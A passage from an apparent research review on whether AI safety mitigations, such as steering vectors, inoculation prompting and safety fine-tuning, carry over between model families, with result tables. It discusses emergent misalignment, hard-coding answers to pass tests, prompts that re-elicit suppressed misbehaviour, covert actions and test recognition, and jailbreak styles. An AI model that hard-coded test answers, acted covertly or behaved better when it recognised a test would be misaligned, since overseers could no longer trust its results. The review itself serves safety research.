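Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the geometry of the activations. Across 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B, steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. Two measurements predicted which behaviours would be reliable. The first is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. If the differences point in many directions, their average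 describes none of them well. The second is separability, which measures how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread. If the two groups overlap, moving an activation in that direction doesn't reliably take it from one group to the other.

In a longer account of the work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) argues that some behaviours have no single straight direction in the model, so adding a fixed vector is too simple a way to steer them, and more data would not fix this.

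Both measurements need only stored activations, so a developer could make them before steering anything. But they come from one model, and *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) suggests that they won't provide a passing threshold that holds across models. Luo and colleagues computed a related coherence score for two behaviours in Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then put each vector through a strict set of statistical tests. Steering English text towards French scored about 0.71 and passed in both models. Steering away from toxic language scored 0.403 in Qwen and 0.402 in DeepSeek, but passed only in DeepSeek. The score ranked the behaviours correctly within each model but did not predict which vectors would pass.

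### Repeating the procedure on 36 models

Most steering studies use a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of vector on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The vectors were meant to make a model do a simple task, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or translating a word, without worked examples in the prompt. These tasks have definite right answers, so a judge's errors can't distort the comparison, though the tasks are not safety behaviours.

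A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. A task vector is the activation at one layer, recorded while the model reads worked examples and then substituted into a run without them. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the model with the vector reached at least half, or at least 90%, of its accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt.

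| Vector and tuning | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default heads and strength | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Tuning made a large difference. The full search covered every layer, eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight numbers of heads from 2 to 1,024. On GPT-J, one of the models in the original research, performance levelled off after about 10 heads. On Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads. A developer who kept the original settings would have concluded that the method fails on Mistral.

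Even so, a quarter of the combinations never reached half of the target accuracy, and this figure is optimistic because it uses the best result from each search. Post-trained models responded better to function vectors on average than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the tested models with 13 billion weights or more.

Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method for making models more truthful. It adds no vector, but it uses the activations of intermediate layers and makes a specific assumption about them. Multiplying any layer's activation by the model's output matrix gives a provisional probability for each possible next token, as though the model had stopped at that layer. Let q_ℓ be these probabilities at layer ℓ, and let *F* be the final layer. DoLa finds the earlier layer *P* whose probabilities differ most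 from the final ones and scores each plausible token *t* by

log [q_F(t) / q_P(t)].

A token scores well if its probability rises a lot between layer *P* and the final layer. DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters gradually through the later layers, so true answers should gain more probability than false ones that merely sound familiar. The DoLa paper reported results only for Llama 1. The next table gives results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The measure, MC1, is the share of questions on which the model gives the single true option the highest probability.

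| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

These are the best results from a search over groups of layers and cut-offs for plausible tokens, and they still include three declines. The gain on Pythia is doubtful too, since its score on a second test of factual accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, while Llama 1 improved on both tests.

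DoLa failed because its assumption about layers did not hold. When the team plotted the provisional probabilities layer by layer, the true and false answers both stayed near zero through most of the model and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an earlier one therefore does little to distinguish the true answer from the false one.

A certifier can't currently tell from a model's published specifications whether steering will work on it. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and attention heads, widths, vocabulary sizes, attention types and context lengths, and found no pattern in where steering worked. The only unusual case they could link to a known difference was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained by distillation and whose early layers already put nearly all the probability on one token. Because the models also differed in training data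 and many other ways, the comparison can't rule out that one of these features affects steering.

### Side effects that change direction

A vector can succeed at its task and still disturb something else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured both effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Let *y* be a model's score on a test before steering and *y*′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1, with higher scores better. Then

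effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over tests of the target behaviour,

entanglement = √[average of (y′ − y)² over all the other tests].

Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in unrelated scores, which keeps gains and losses from canceling. If one unrelated score rises by 0.06 and another falls by 0.08, entanglement is about 0.07.

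The team tried five methods. CAA is the recipe described above. DIM removes the average-difference direction throughout the model, and ACE does the same but restores a typical baseline value. PCA uses the direction in which the contrasting activations vary most, and LAT uses the direction in which differences between random pairs of them vary most. For each model, the team searched for the best layer and strength, rejecting settings that changed its responses to ordinary instructions too much. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for steering against hallucination, the invention or distortion of facts. A negative number means hallucination got worse.

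| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |

PCA offered the best trade-off on Llama but made Gemma worse. ACE was best on Qwen and worst on Gemma. Each model had its own refitted vectors and a fresh search for settings, so these differences can't come from copying settings between models.

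The side effects were even harder to predict. The team asked each model, with and without steering, whether it agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions. Steering against intrinsic hallucination, in which a model contradicts a document it has been given, moved Gemma's answers to the left and Llama's to the right, although none of the training examples concerned party politics. A developer who had checked only Gemma would have predicted the wrong direction for Llama. Across the hallucination experiments, the shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right, and the largest came when the team dropped its limit on changes to ordinary responses.

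Siu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, though they did not test it. Models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap, and which ones overlap may vary between models. Steering one concept would then also affect different concepts in different models.

Some results were more uniform. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% in every setting. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, LAT gave the best tradeoff for reducing social bias at all three sizes tested, and ACE gave the best tradeoff for reducing hallucination at the two larger sizes. Tests on a small model seem a reasonable guide to which method to use on a larger model in the same family, but not to how big the effect will be.

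A gate that applies the vector only when a prompt seems to call for it often reduces the side effects, but it gives the operator another component to refit. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combines such a gate with two vectors. One pushes responses to harmful requests towards refusal, and the other towards explaining the refusal and suggesting something safe. The team used layer 13 with starting strengths of 1.5 and 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 14 with strengths of 5.0 and 3.0 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

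Steering raised the share of responses offering a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1% on Llama, but on Qwen the share fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%. Qwen already behaved much as the designers wanted, so it had little room to improve. Steering also increased the share of Llama's alternatives that contained unsafe material from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because Llama now offered many more alternatives, the share of all its responses with an unsafe one rose from about 2% to 13%.

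A reasonable design for the gate can work much better on one model than on another. When a version that read only the steered layer fired on Llama, the input was harmful 74% of the time. On Qwen it fired on nearly everything, and only 39% of those inputs were harmful. Averaging the signal over all layers raised the share of harmful inputs to 96% on Llama and 99% on Qwen. AdaSteer, a rival method that Kwon and colleagues ran for comparison, only slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on school-level maths problems, from 74.6% to 71.8%, but cut Qwen's from 82.9% to 7.4%. Researchers may tune rivals' methods less carefully than their own, so the drop may overstate AdaSteer's weakness on Qwen. Even so, an operator who tested only on Llama would have missed this kind of failure.

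### Mapping a direction into another family

If models represented a behaviour in similar ways, a developer could find its direction once and translate it for each new model. Syed tested this for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on the same set of about 6,000 examples of code with security holes, then measured code spillover, which is how many of 115 responses contained uncalled-for code or references to insecure programming.

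The direction for each model was its mean activation after fine-tuning minus its mean activation before. Subtracting it lowered spillover from 70 responses to 32 in Qwen, from 83 to 32 in Llama, from 55 to 17 in Ministral and from 49 to 28 in Gemma. Fine-tuning Qwen the same way on secure code produced no usable direction, so the direction reflects what the model learned rather than the effect of retraining in general.

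Any sufficiently large disturbance might stop a model from writing stray code, even if it is unrelated to misalignment. Syed therefore repeated each test with control vectors of the same length, a check that most steering studies lack. These vectors pointed in a random direction, pointed at right angles to the real direction, or came from the wrong layer or source model. The real vector counted as specific only if every control reduced stray code by less than half as much. The directions for Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed. Gemma's was borderline because one of four random vectors reached that threshold.

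To translate a direction, Syed ran pairs of models on the same prompts and fitted a matrix W that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

X_target ≈ X_source W, and then v_target = v_source W.

W was fitted by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large entries. Six of the twelve possible transfers reduced spillover substantially, and the other six changed it by at most one response.

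| Transfer | Spillover before | After | Passed every control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | No |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | No |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | No |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | No |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | No |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | No |

In all six cases, a random vector of the same length achieved at least half of the mapped vector's reduction. The mapped vectors changed behaviour, but there is no good evidence that they did so by acting on misalignment. Without these random-vector controls, the table would look like strong evidence of transfer between families.

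Vector length may account for much of the pattern. Syed's effect sizes for the four original directions were 614 for Gemma, 96 for Qwen, 24 for Ministral and 19 for Llama. The number of successful transfers out of each model follows the same order: three, two, one and none. If the vectors from Gemma and Qwen were much longer after transfer than the receiving models' own directions, almost any vector of that length might have disrupted those models. This conjecture would explain why random vectors had little effect in the tests within a model but a large effect in the tests between models.

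The difference matters to an auditor because a disruptive vector and a corrective one can lower the failure rate by the same amount. Suppose a developer reports that a steering vector imported from another model cut failures from 79 to 33. If a random vector does nearly as well, the developer has shown only that disturbing the model suppresses this symptom. The disturbance may damage abilities that the audit didn't test, and the underlying tendency may reappear in a form that the test doesn't count. This is especially likely with code spillover, since a model can stop inserting code and still give bad advice. An auditor could ask for results from a few random vectors of equal length, which would take the developer little work to produce.

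In Syed's results, mapped directions separated misaligned activations from normal ones with 77% to 90% accuracy on several pairs of models, so they might help to screen a model even where they can't correct it. The models were small, with one to three billion weights, and the maps came from only 115 prompts, so the failure to correct may not extend to larger models or better maps.

Passing a random control isn't conclusive either. Luo and colleagues compared a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with users' mistakes with 320 random vectors, each scaled to disturb unrelated text by the same amount. None matched the real vector, although on average they produced about a quarter of its effect. But other vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given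 direction, so beating them shows that the direction matters, but not that it is the right one.

Luo and colleagues tested steering on Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using questions in which the user asserted something false and matching ones in which the user was right. They scored each model in two ways, and steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. It also lowered three of the four when the user was right, which suggests that it had made the models more likely to disagree rather than more accurate. Testing only with mistaken users would have missed this. On a fresh set of fact-checking questions, steering strengthened Qwen's preference for the correct answer, did not reliably strengthen DeepSeek's, and weakened Gemma 3 27B's.

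### From a small model to its larger sibling

Mapping has worked better within a family. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied models that can call software tools, such as one that filters job applicants. A model may refuse a harmful request in words but still propose the harmful call, so the team counted calls and ignored the text. To find a direction in a small model, they weighted its activation on each prompt by how far its rate of harmful calls on that prompt was above or below the average. They then mapped the direction to a larger model of the same family.

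Their map was more careful than Syed's. They fitted it on 1,024 harmless inputs, none of which appeared in the safety tests, and first compressed each model's activations to the 256 components that varied most. If d_S is the direction in the small model, the direction in the large one is

d_R = W d_S / ‖W d_S‖.

Dividing by the length means the map gives only a direction. The team then chose the strength by trying several on the larger model and rejecting any that lowered its accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than five points.

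A direction from each family's 8B model lowered the larger model's rate of harmful calls by 35.15 points on Llama 3.1 70B (from 48% to 13%) and by 7.65 points on Ministral 3 14B (from 19% to 11%). Accuracy on 914 legitimate tool tasks did not change on Llama and fell by 0.77 points on Ministral. The larger Qwen 3.5 model made no eligible calls in the trials used to choose a steering strength, so the team had nothing to reduce and selected no intervention.

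These vectors passed the test that Syed's mapped vectors failed, since random vectors of the same length changed the larger models' rates by at most 1.63 points. As another control, Bonás and colleagues subtracted a direction for making tool calls of any kind, harmful or not. This also lowered harmful calls, by 28 points on Llama and by 10 on Ministral, where it lowered them more than the mapped safety direction did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the models less likely to use any tool when a request is harmful, although the results on legitimate tasks show that they could still use tools.

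The size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. Three language models assessed every candidate call by Llama 3.1 70B:

| Judge | Harmful before | Harmful after | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 15.0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.4% | 13.0% | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18.3% | 5.9% | 68% |

Steering reduced the rate of harmful calls by between 12.38 percentage points, with Grok as the judge, and 38.62, with Claude. All three judges' ratings support the conclusion that steering removed roughly 70% of the harmful calls, because the ratings differed mainly in how many calls were counted as harmful before steering. But if a rule required a 20-point improvement, or a final rate below 10%, whether the result met it would depend on the judge.

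Steering also weakened between languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction fitted in one language lowered harmful calls by an average of 44 points in that language and 20 points in the other four. Directions fitted in other languages worked least well in Hindi, where they lowered the rate by 5 points, compared with 40 for the direction fitted in Hindi.

PRISM is good evidence that sibling models share some of the relevant structure, and it agrees with the earlier transfers between small and large Llama 3 models. It is weaker evidence that transfer would make a mandate easy to meet, because building the map requires activations from both models, and choosing the steering strength requires testing the larger model on harmful requests. A developer with that much access could fit a direction in the larger model from scratch. Fitting a direction this way lowered harmful calls on Llama by 30 points,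 compared with 35 for the mapped direction. On Ministral, it lowered them by 3 points at the strength the selection procedure chose, and by 11 at the strength used for the mapped direction.

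## Safety training applied to different base models

Developers can repeat safety training on a new model, just as they can repeat steering. The recipe has four parts: the data, the objective, the order of the stages and the strength of the training. The objective is the quantity that training optimizes, such as the probability of a curated answer in SFT. Strength covers the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Any of these parts can determine the outcome. For example, DPO widened the faithfulness gap in all four pipelines that Zahraei and colleagues studied. Even if a developer copies all four parts, the new model starts from different weights.

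In SFT, the effect of an example depends on how well the model already predicts it. If the model gives probability *p* to the next token in the example, then

loss = −log p,

and a training step pushes up the model's raw score for that token in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.05 for a model that gives the token a probability of 0.95, and 19 times as strong for a model that gives it 0.05. Identical data can therefore change two models by very different amounts, as the insecure code did in Syed's experiment.

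### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning data often teaches a model an unwanted behavior along with a useful skill. For example, programming solutions that hard-code the answers a test expects may teach a model to cheat as well as to write Python. Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), proposed the same remedy. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples, asking for the unwanted behavior, and leaves it out when the model is deployed.

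The instruction already makes the bad answer more probable, so 1 − p is smaller and training changes the model less. The model also learns to associate the habit with the instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6, one of its commercial models.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that game a measure of success, and odd tastes in art and music. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. The same sentence also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen 2.5 32B. This is good evidence that the method can work on another developer's model without new wording, although the fine-tuning caused less misalignment in these two models to begin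 with.

Another of their experiments shows how much the result can depend on what a model has already learned. They first taught Qwen 2.5 7B to answer in German when the system prompt named the model Alice and in Spanish when it named the model Bob. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage and ran the second unchanged, the model answered in German as Bob too. The instruction kept the German training from changing Bob's language only when the model already associated Alice with German.

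Wichers and colleagues looked for a way to choose the instruction. They measured how strongly each candidate produced the bad behaviour before training, then how well it worked as an inoculation. The table shows the correlation between these two measurements.

| Model | Bad behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Scoring reviews by their topic | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Toxic replies | 0.69 |
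| Mixtral Instruct | Hard-coding | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with users' mistakes | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Hard-coding | No candidate produced any |

These correlations compare instructions within one model, so they are only indirect evidence about which models the method suits. They do support testing candidate instructions on the model the developer plans to train. However, they include irrelevant instructions, such as one to follow a style guide, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is among serious candidates.

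The last row is evidence against the simple explanation, because inoculation worked on Qwen 2 even though no instruction made it hard-code answers before training. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions after training only on cheating examples than it had before training. One possible reason is that the model learned to follow instructions during the same fine-tuning, so the instruction began to have an effect partway through.

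Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how well it works. On Gemma, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that "You are malicious" almost eliminated misalignment in their insecure-code experiment, while "You are evil" reduced it significantly less.

### Models that refuse the instruction or cannot follow it

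If inoculation relies on the instruction producing the bad behaviour, it should fail on a model that doesn't follow the instruction. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three such cases in *Inoculation Adapters*. In the first, a safety-trained model refused an instruction to write hate speech. In the second, the model was told to answer in a cipher it did not know. The third used a base model, which doesn't reliably follow instructions. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the hate speech or the cipher, and it was among the least effective methods across the three cases.

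In the hate-speech case, earlier safety training caused the failure. A model that already refuses such requests may therefore benefit less from this recipe than one that complies, and a developer who uses both measures has to consider which to apply first.

Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. They trained one adapter on the bad trait alone and froze it. They left it attached while they trained a second adapter on the mixed data, then discarded the first. The frozen adapter supplies the bad trait during training, so the method doesn't depend on the model following a prompt.

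This worked well in all three cases, but it is refitted transfer because each model needs an adapter trained on its own weights. In nine experiments on five model families, the adapters gave a better tradeoff, on average, between suppressing the bad trait and keeping the good one. Results varied a lot between experiments, and the confidence intervals are too wide to say how large the advantage is.

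### One recipe on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) improved the recipe by exempting some examples from the inoculation prompt. Its stratified version takes 5% of the dataset, all examples known to be free of the bad trait, and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training data. These examples get ordinary prompts, and the rest get the inoculation prompt. In six experiments on Mistral, Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, the stratified version always leaked less than the original, meaning that less of the bad trait appeared under prompts that didn't ask for it. The same proportions worked each time, which suggests that they carry over between models. But each experiment paired a model with a different trait, so the results can't show how much the benefit depends on the model.

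Africa and Holmes fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3.1 32B on the same tasks, using 5,000 examples per task and adapters of the same size. They compared stratified inoculation with their own variant, which replaces the English instruction with an invented token. They first train this token to stand for the bad trait, then delete it before deployment so that no user can type it. The table shows leakage on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The figures for hard-coding and false agreement are percentages of answers, and the others are average scores.

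| Bad behaviour | Model | No inoculation | English instruction | Invented token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | Qwen | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| | Gemma | 98.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| | OLMo | 87.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Gaming a measure | Qwen | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| | Gemma | 80.7 | 17.7 | 15.3 |
| | OLMo | 44.2 | 31.3 | 18.6 |
| False agreement | Qwen | 29.8 | 17.7 | 27.4 |
| | OLMo | 14.9 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
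| Harassment | Qwen | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| | Gemma | 22.8 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| | OLMo | 8.8 | 20.3 | 19.7 |

(Gemma has no row for false agreement because the fine-tuning did not make it agree with users' mistakes.)

The recipe carried over well for hard-coding, where the English instruction cut leakage to about 5% on all three models. The instruction lowered the score for gaming a measure by about 62 points on Qwen and 63 on Gemma, but only 13 on OLMo. It lowered the harassment score slightly on Qwen and Gemma but more than doubled it on OLMo.

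The three inoculated models nevertheless ended with similar harassment scores, between 18 and 20. The effects differ mainly because OLMo scored much lower without inoculation. A regulator who compared only the final scores would think the recipe works consistently, but a developer working with OLMo would do better not to use it. How well the recipe transfers also depends on the behaviour, so a good result on hard-coding would not have reliably predicted the result on harassment.

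There is little controlled evidence on safety training across model families, and this comparison is some of the best available. The models are close in size and received similar training. But the comparison includes only one model from each family, so the results can't show whether OLMo's differences come from the family or from that particular model.

The side effects also varied between models. In its main experiments, the team wanted the models to keep including the historical background found in the training answers. Qwen and Gemma included it about as often with the invented token as with the English instruction, or more often. OLMo included it in 15 to 49% of answers with the token, compared with about 50% with the English instruction.

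The team also tried gradient routing, which directs what a model learns from flagged examples into extra weights and then deletes those weights. Every model hard-coded least with this method, but the share of problems solved correctly fell to 50% on OLMo, 32% on Gemma and almost none on Qwen. The researchers marked the Qwen runs as failures. With the English instruction, the models solved 60 to 67% of the problems.

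A related training method did not transfer reliably even within one model family. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested it on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family. Before post-training, they trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a context marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that token in the prompt. When tested without the token, the 120-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to questions about similar topics 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without those documents. On other tests, the rates were 17% and 41%.

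The benefit did not appear reliably in the 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the method is sensitive to its training settings, in which case retuning them might restore the benefit. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on similar topics and about as well on broader misalignment, and it used far fewer resources.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

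Inoculation makes the bad behaviour conditional on a cue without removing it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen 2.5 7B with the malicious-assistant sentence while training it on several kinds of bad advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with that sentence as the system prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models also misbehaved under benign system prompts that did not resemble the training instruction. The original model did not misbehave under the same prompts.

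The most dangerous prompts may differ between families. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues measured how similar each test prompt was to the inoculation prompt, both in its text and in the activations it produced. For misalignment, trigger strength correlated more closely with activation similarity than with text similarity. The rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.67 respectively in the 7B model, and 0.77 and 0.51 in a 14B model. Both models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a tester can't compile a reliable list of triggers by reading the inoculation prompt, and a list compiled for one family may miss the worst triggers in another.

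The invented token is meant to block this route, but how well it worked depended on the model. When Africa and Holmes asked for hard-coded solutions in English, models inoculated with the English instruction complied 76 to 81% of the time. With the invented token, the rate was 30% for Qwen, 10% for OLMo and 74% for Gemma. The original Gemma complied 97% of the time without any bad training, so the token had little chance of hiding the behaviour.

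Inoculation can also affect obedience to bad requests differently in different versions of one model family. Wichers and colleagues inoculated Qwen 2 7B base and Qwen 2.5 7B base against hard-coding. Compared with the same model trained without inoculation, Qwen 2 was no more likely to hard-code on request and slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests in general, while Qwen 2.5 was more likely to do both.

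### Safety examples for reasoning models

The clearest case of the same settings working on several models comes from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests and had DeepSeek R1 reason through and answer each one based on a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results, and the team kept 1,000 of the best, balanced across types of harm.

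They fine-tuned five models on these examples, with five passes over the data and the same default learning rate. DeepSeek had made all five by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. The table gives average scores for three of the models on four safety tests and five reasoning tests, before and after the safety training.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
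|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

The five models' safety scores started 20 points apart and finished within 5 points of each other. On average, safety scores rose by 40 points and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. A developer with another model of this kind has good reason to try the published settings first.

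But these models, though from different families, had all learned to reason from R1. R1 also wrote the safety examples, so the examples probably resembled what the models already produced. When Wang and colleagues used the same data on ordinary chat models, it suited them less well, and they were more likely to lose other abilities. The result is therefore strong evidence of transfer between models with different pretraining but similar post-training, and much weaker evidence for models that differ in both.

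*Safety Tax* (2025) is named for the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause in such models. Wang and colleagues found a small but uneven tax. The larger of the two Qwen models lost 3 points overall and 5.5 on programming, while the other two models lost about 1 point overall. Both Qwen models also dropped almost 7 points on a mathematics contest, but the contest had only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to two answers.

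Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, kept the procedure the same but built separate training data for each model. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on harmful requests and kept the requests that produced unsafe answers. They paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from an unrelated model, then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs. With about 2,000 examples, attack success fell by 10 to 30% on topics and attack styles left out of training. The computing cost was about $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the larger ones.

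This is good evidence that a cheap procedure can work on two families after refitting, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that size and family strongly influenced how far a model's safety could improve. Their judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human raters 78% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Because the judge is itself a Llama model, its accuracy may differ between Llama and Qwen.

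### Training against covert action

OpenAI used the same method to train two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. The models learned to read a written specification against scheming and reason about it before acting. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that, across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both models.

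Both models come from one developer, so this consistency is weak evidence of how the recipe would work on Llama or Gemma. The recipe also requires a model that can reason about the specification. OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained, and warns that the results may partly reflect a growing ability to recognise tests. If safety training improves that ability, failures will fall more in tests than in real use. A comparison between families could then favour the model that is best at recognising tests.

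### Shared settings and fresh ones

A comparison of recipes can mislead when every model or method gets the same settings. One example comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared two unlearning methods on LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that takes images and text. Each method's score was its performance on material to keep minus its performance on material to forget. Both methods used the same settings in each comparison, and the method with the higher score changed depending on those settings. The paper concludes that a fair test in such models needs a separate search for settings for each method, and notes that most existing benchmarks don't do one.

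The experiment used one model, so it isn't evidence about differences between families, but the same problem can arise when a study applies one method to several models. As with the function vectors on Mistral, a method that fails with settings chosen for another model may work after a new search for settings on the model being tested.

This search takes far more compute when the mitigation is filtering harmful documents out of the pretraining data. Developers apply the filter before training, so they cannot add it to a finished model from another family. Measuring its effect on a new family would take at least two pretraining runs, one with the filter and one without, plus another run for each additional filter setting.

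## How much of the difference between models is real?

A flawed experiment can make a mitigation seem to work on one model and fail on another. The second model may have had little room to improve, the sample may have been small, or the judge may have scored one model's answers incorrectly. Researchers may also have tuned the method more on one model, or published only the surprising results. If such errors explain most of the variation, a rule that requires a specific technique is less risky than the reported differences suggest.

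In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman tested four defences on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 20 attack prompts. Ten prompts disguised a harmful request, for example in a cipher, and ten asked the model to play a character without restrictions. One defence used a model to paraphrase each prompt, to strip out the trick, before the target model answered it. Paraphrasing cut successful attacks on Llama from 9 of 20 to 1, but on Mistral they rose from 10 to 12.

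### Twenty prompts per model

The standard error measures how far a result typically strays by chance. For e(m), with failure rates of p₀ without the mitigation and p₁ with it, each measured on *n* prompts, it is

SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

This treats the two runs as independent, which is only roughly right because they used the same prompts.

On Mistral, e(m) is −10 points with a standard error of about 16. If paraphrasing did nothing, a change at least this large would occur about half the time, so the rise is no evidence of harm. On Llama, e(m) is 40 points with a standard error of 12, which is hard to explain by chance.

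It doesn't follow that the models differ. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviews, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing two groups by whether each result is statistically significant, because a non-significant result may only reflect a lack of data. The right test compares the two effects directly. They differ by 40 − (−10) = 50 points, with a standard error of √(12² + 16²) = 20. If the true effects were equal, a gap of 2.5 standard errors or more would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

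That figure is too favourable, because paraphrasing was singled out only after the results were known. The other three defences had similar effects on both models. A safety reminder lowered attack success by 40 points on each, a keyword filter lowered it by 20 on Llama and 15 on Mistral, and a filter for odd-looking text had no effect on either. Across four defences, the probability that chance alone would produce at least one gap this large is nearly 5%.

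Small samples also weaken evidence of transfer. The reminder had the same measured effect on both models, but the standard error of the difference is 18 points, so the true effects could easily be 30 points apart. Reducing the standard error of the paraphrasing comparison to 5 points would take about 300 prompts per model.

### Refusals counted as successes

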